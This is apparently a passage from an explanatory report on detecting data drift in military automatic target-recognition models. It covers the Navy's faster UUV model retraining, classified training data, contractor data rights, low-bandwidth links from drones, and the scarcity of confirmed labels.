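The project's best-known result is faster model updates. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023 and cut the time to update a model by 97%, from six months to a few days. The figures are consistent, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days.

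The 97% figure measures only the reduction in update time, not accuracy or how long the monitor takes to notice a change. A replacement model delivered in five days can be better or worse than the old one. Suppose a subtle shift takes six weeks to detect, as in the earlier example with 100 images a day from five passes. With a six-month update, the new model arrives about 225 days after the shift begins. With the faster update, it arrives after about 48 days. The total delay falls by 79%, and detection accounts for 42 of the remaining 48 days.

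The exercise is evidence that a military team can retrain a model much faster than before. It is weaker evidence for aerial and satellite reconnaissance, because underwater recognition often relies on sonar, for which cloud cover, sun elevation and off-nadir angle have no direct equivalent. Project Maven is closer in subject. Its reported drop in accuracy in bad weather would be a good reason to monitor its inputs, but we can't tell from an accuracy figure whether anyone does.

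### Training data that the user may not see

A military classifier's training images may have a higher security classification than the network operators use, and allies may not be allowed to see them at all. The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to give test organisations access to training data and its metadata, but it doesn't give operators the same access.

Operators can run some drift checks without the training images. If the developers release only a table of how many training images fall into each range of off-nadir angle, operators can calculate the population stability index and an approximate KS statistic, and check for angles outside the training range. They can't use nearest-neighbour distances or train a domain classifier, because both need measurements for individual images. The manual also calls for model cards, short documents that describe a model's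 uses and limits. A card with accuracy figures for each range of angles would let operators estimate how a new mix of angles would affect accuracy.

Even a summary table can reveal secrets. The finest ground sample distance in a training set shows how much detail a satellite can record, and a list of latitudes shows where forces have been collecting images. Listing wider ranges in the table reveals less but makes the monitor less sensitive.

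Secrecy can also obstruct the response to an alert. If the contractor's engineers who can retrain the model lack clearance for the operational images, only analysts who can't retrain it will be able to see what changed.

### Contractors' data and models

A contractor may own the training images, the model or both, so the comparisons a government team can make depend on which of these it has obtained.

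| What the team has | What it can compare |
|---|---|
| Counts of training images by angle, sensor and so on | Metadata, one variable at a time |
| Training images, but not the model | Metadata, image statistics, and embeddings from a general-purpose network |
| The model, but not its training images | Outputs and embeddings, against those for the team's own test images |

The manual is meant to prevent these gaps by requiring programme managers to make the relevant datasets, trained models and data rights available to the test team. Test organisations must also work with programme managers on contract terms, including access to the model's parameters and training settings. But the manual doesn't by itself change contracts signed before December 2024, and access for testing may not include permission to retrain the model or to let another company do so.

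Drift is harder to detect with commercial and open-source models, which the June memorandum encourages the Pentagon to adapt, according to Gallego's office. Anyone can compute embeddings with a model whose parameters are public, but its developers may not have published the training images or a description of them. Without either, the user can't check whether a new viewing angle falls within the range covered in training. The practical substitute is to compare new images with government images on which the model has passed a test. An alert would then mean that the new images differ from the tested conditions, which is arguably more useful for an operator to know than that they differ from the training data.

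### Thin links from the field

Each of the three Defense Innovation Unit pages lists "efficient data exfiltration", a way to get data off the vehicles, among the Pentagon's needs. Monitoring needs little bandwidth. The table shows how long it takes to send a batch of 200 images, or measurements of them, over a link that carries 10,000 bits per second.

| Sent for each image | Size in bytes | Time for 200 images |
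|---|---|---|
| 12 metadata values and image statistics | 48 | 8 seconds |
| An embedding of 512 numbers | 2,048 | 5.5 minutes |
| The image itself, 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in greyscale | 1,000,000 | 44 hours |

A drone could therefore measure its images on board and send only the results. After an alert, however, analysts need the images themselves, because they cannot label an image from statistics such as its mean brightness. Sending the 160 images needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 89% to 81% would occupy this link for about 36 hours. Tenfold compression would cut that to under four hours, but it would also remove fine detail that may matter for analysis or retraining. Where crews recover the drone after each mission, it is simpler to download the images then and accept the delay.

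### Few confirmed labels

The manual requires test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operating environment. These records are useful because confirmed labels from hostile territory are very rare. But the records aren't a random sample, since they will seldom include missed targets.

Exercises are a better source of labels, because the organisers place the vehicles or dummy mines and know where each one is. They can also include decoys, low sun and steep viewing angles, which are rare in the existing data. But exercises take place on familiar ground with friendly equipment, so a model can do well in them and still fail on an opponent's vehicles.

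The rule on independent testing makes labels even scarcer, because an image in the independent test set can't also be used for training. Suppose a unit confirms 100 independent images a month and reserves half for testing. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 89% to 84% takes about 390 labels, which would take nearly eight months to collect. A programme that can retrain a model in five days would have to wait that long to find out whether the new model was five points worse.
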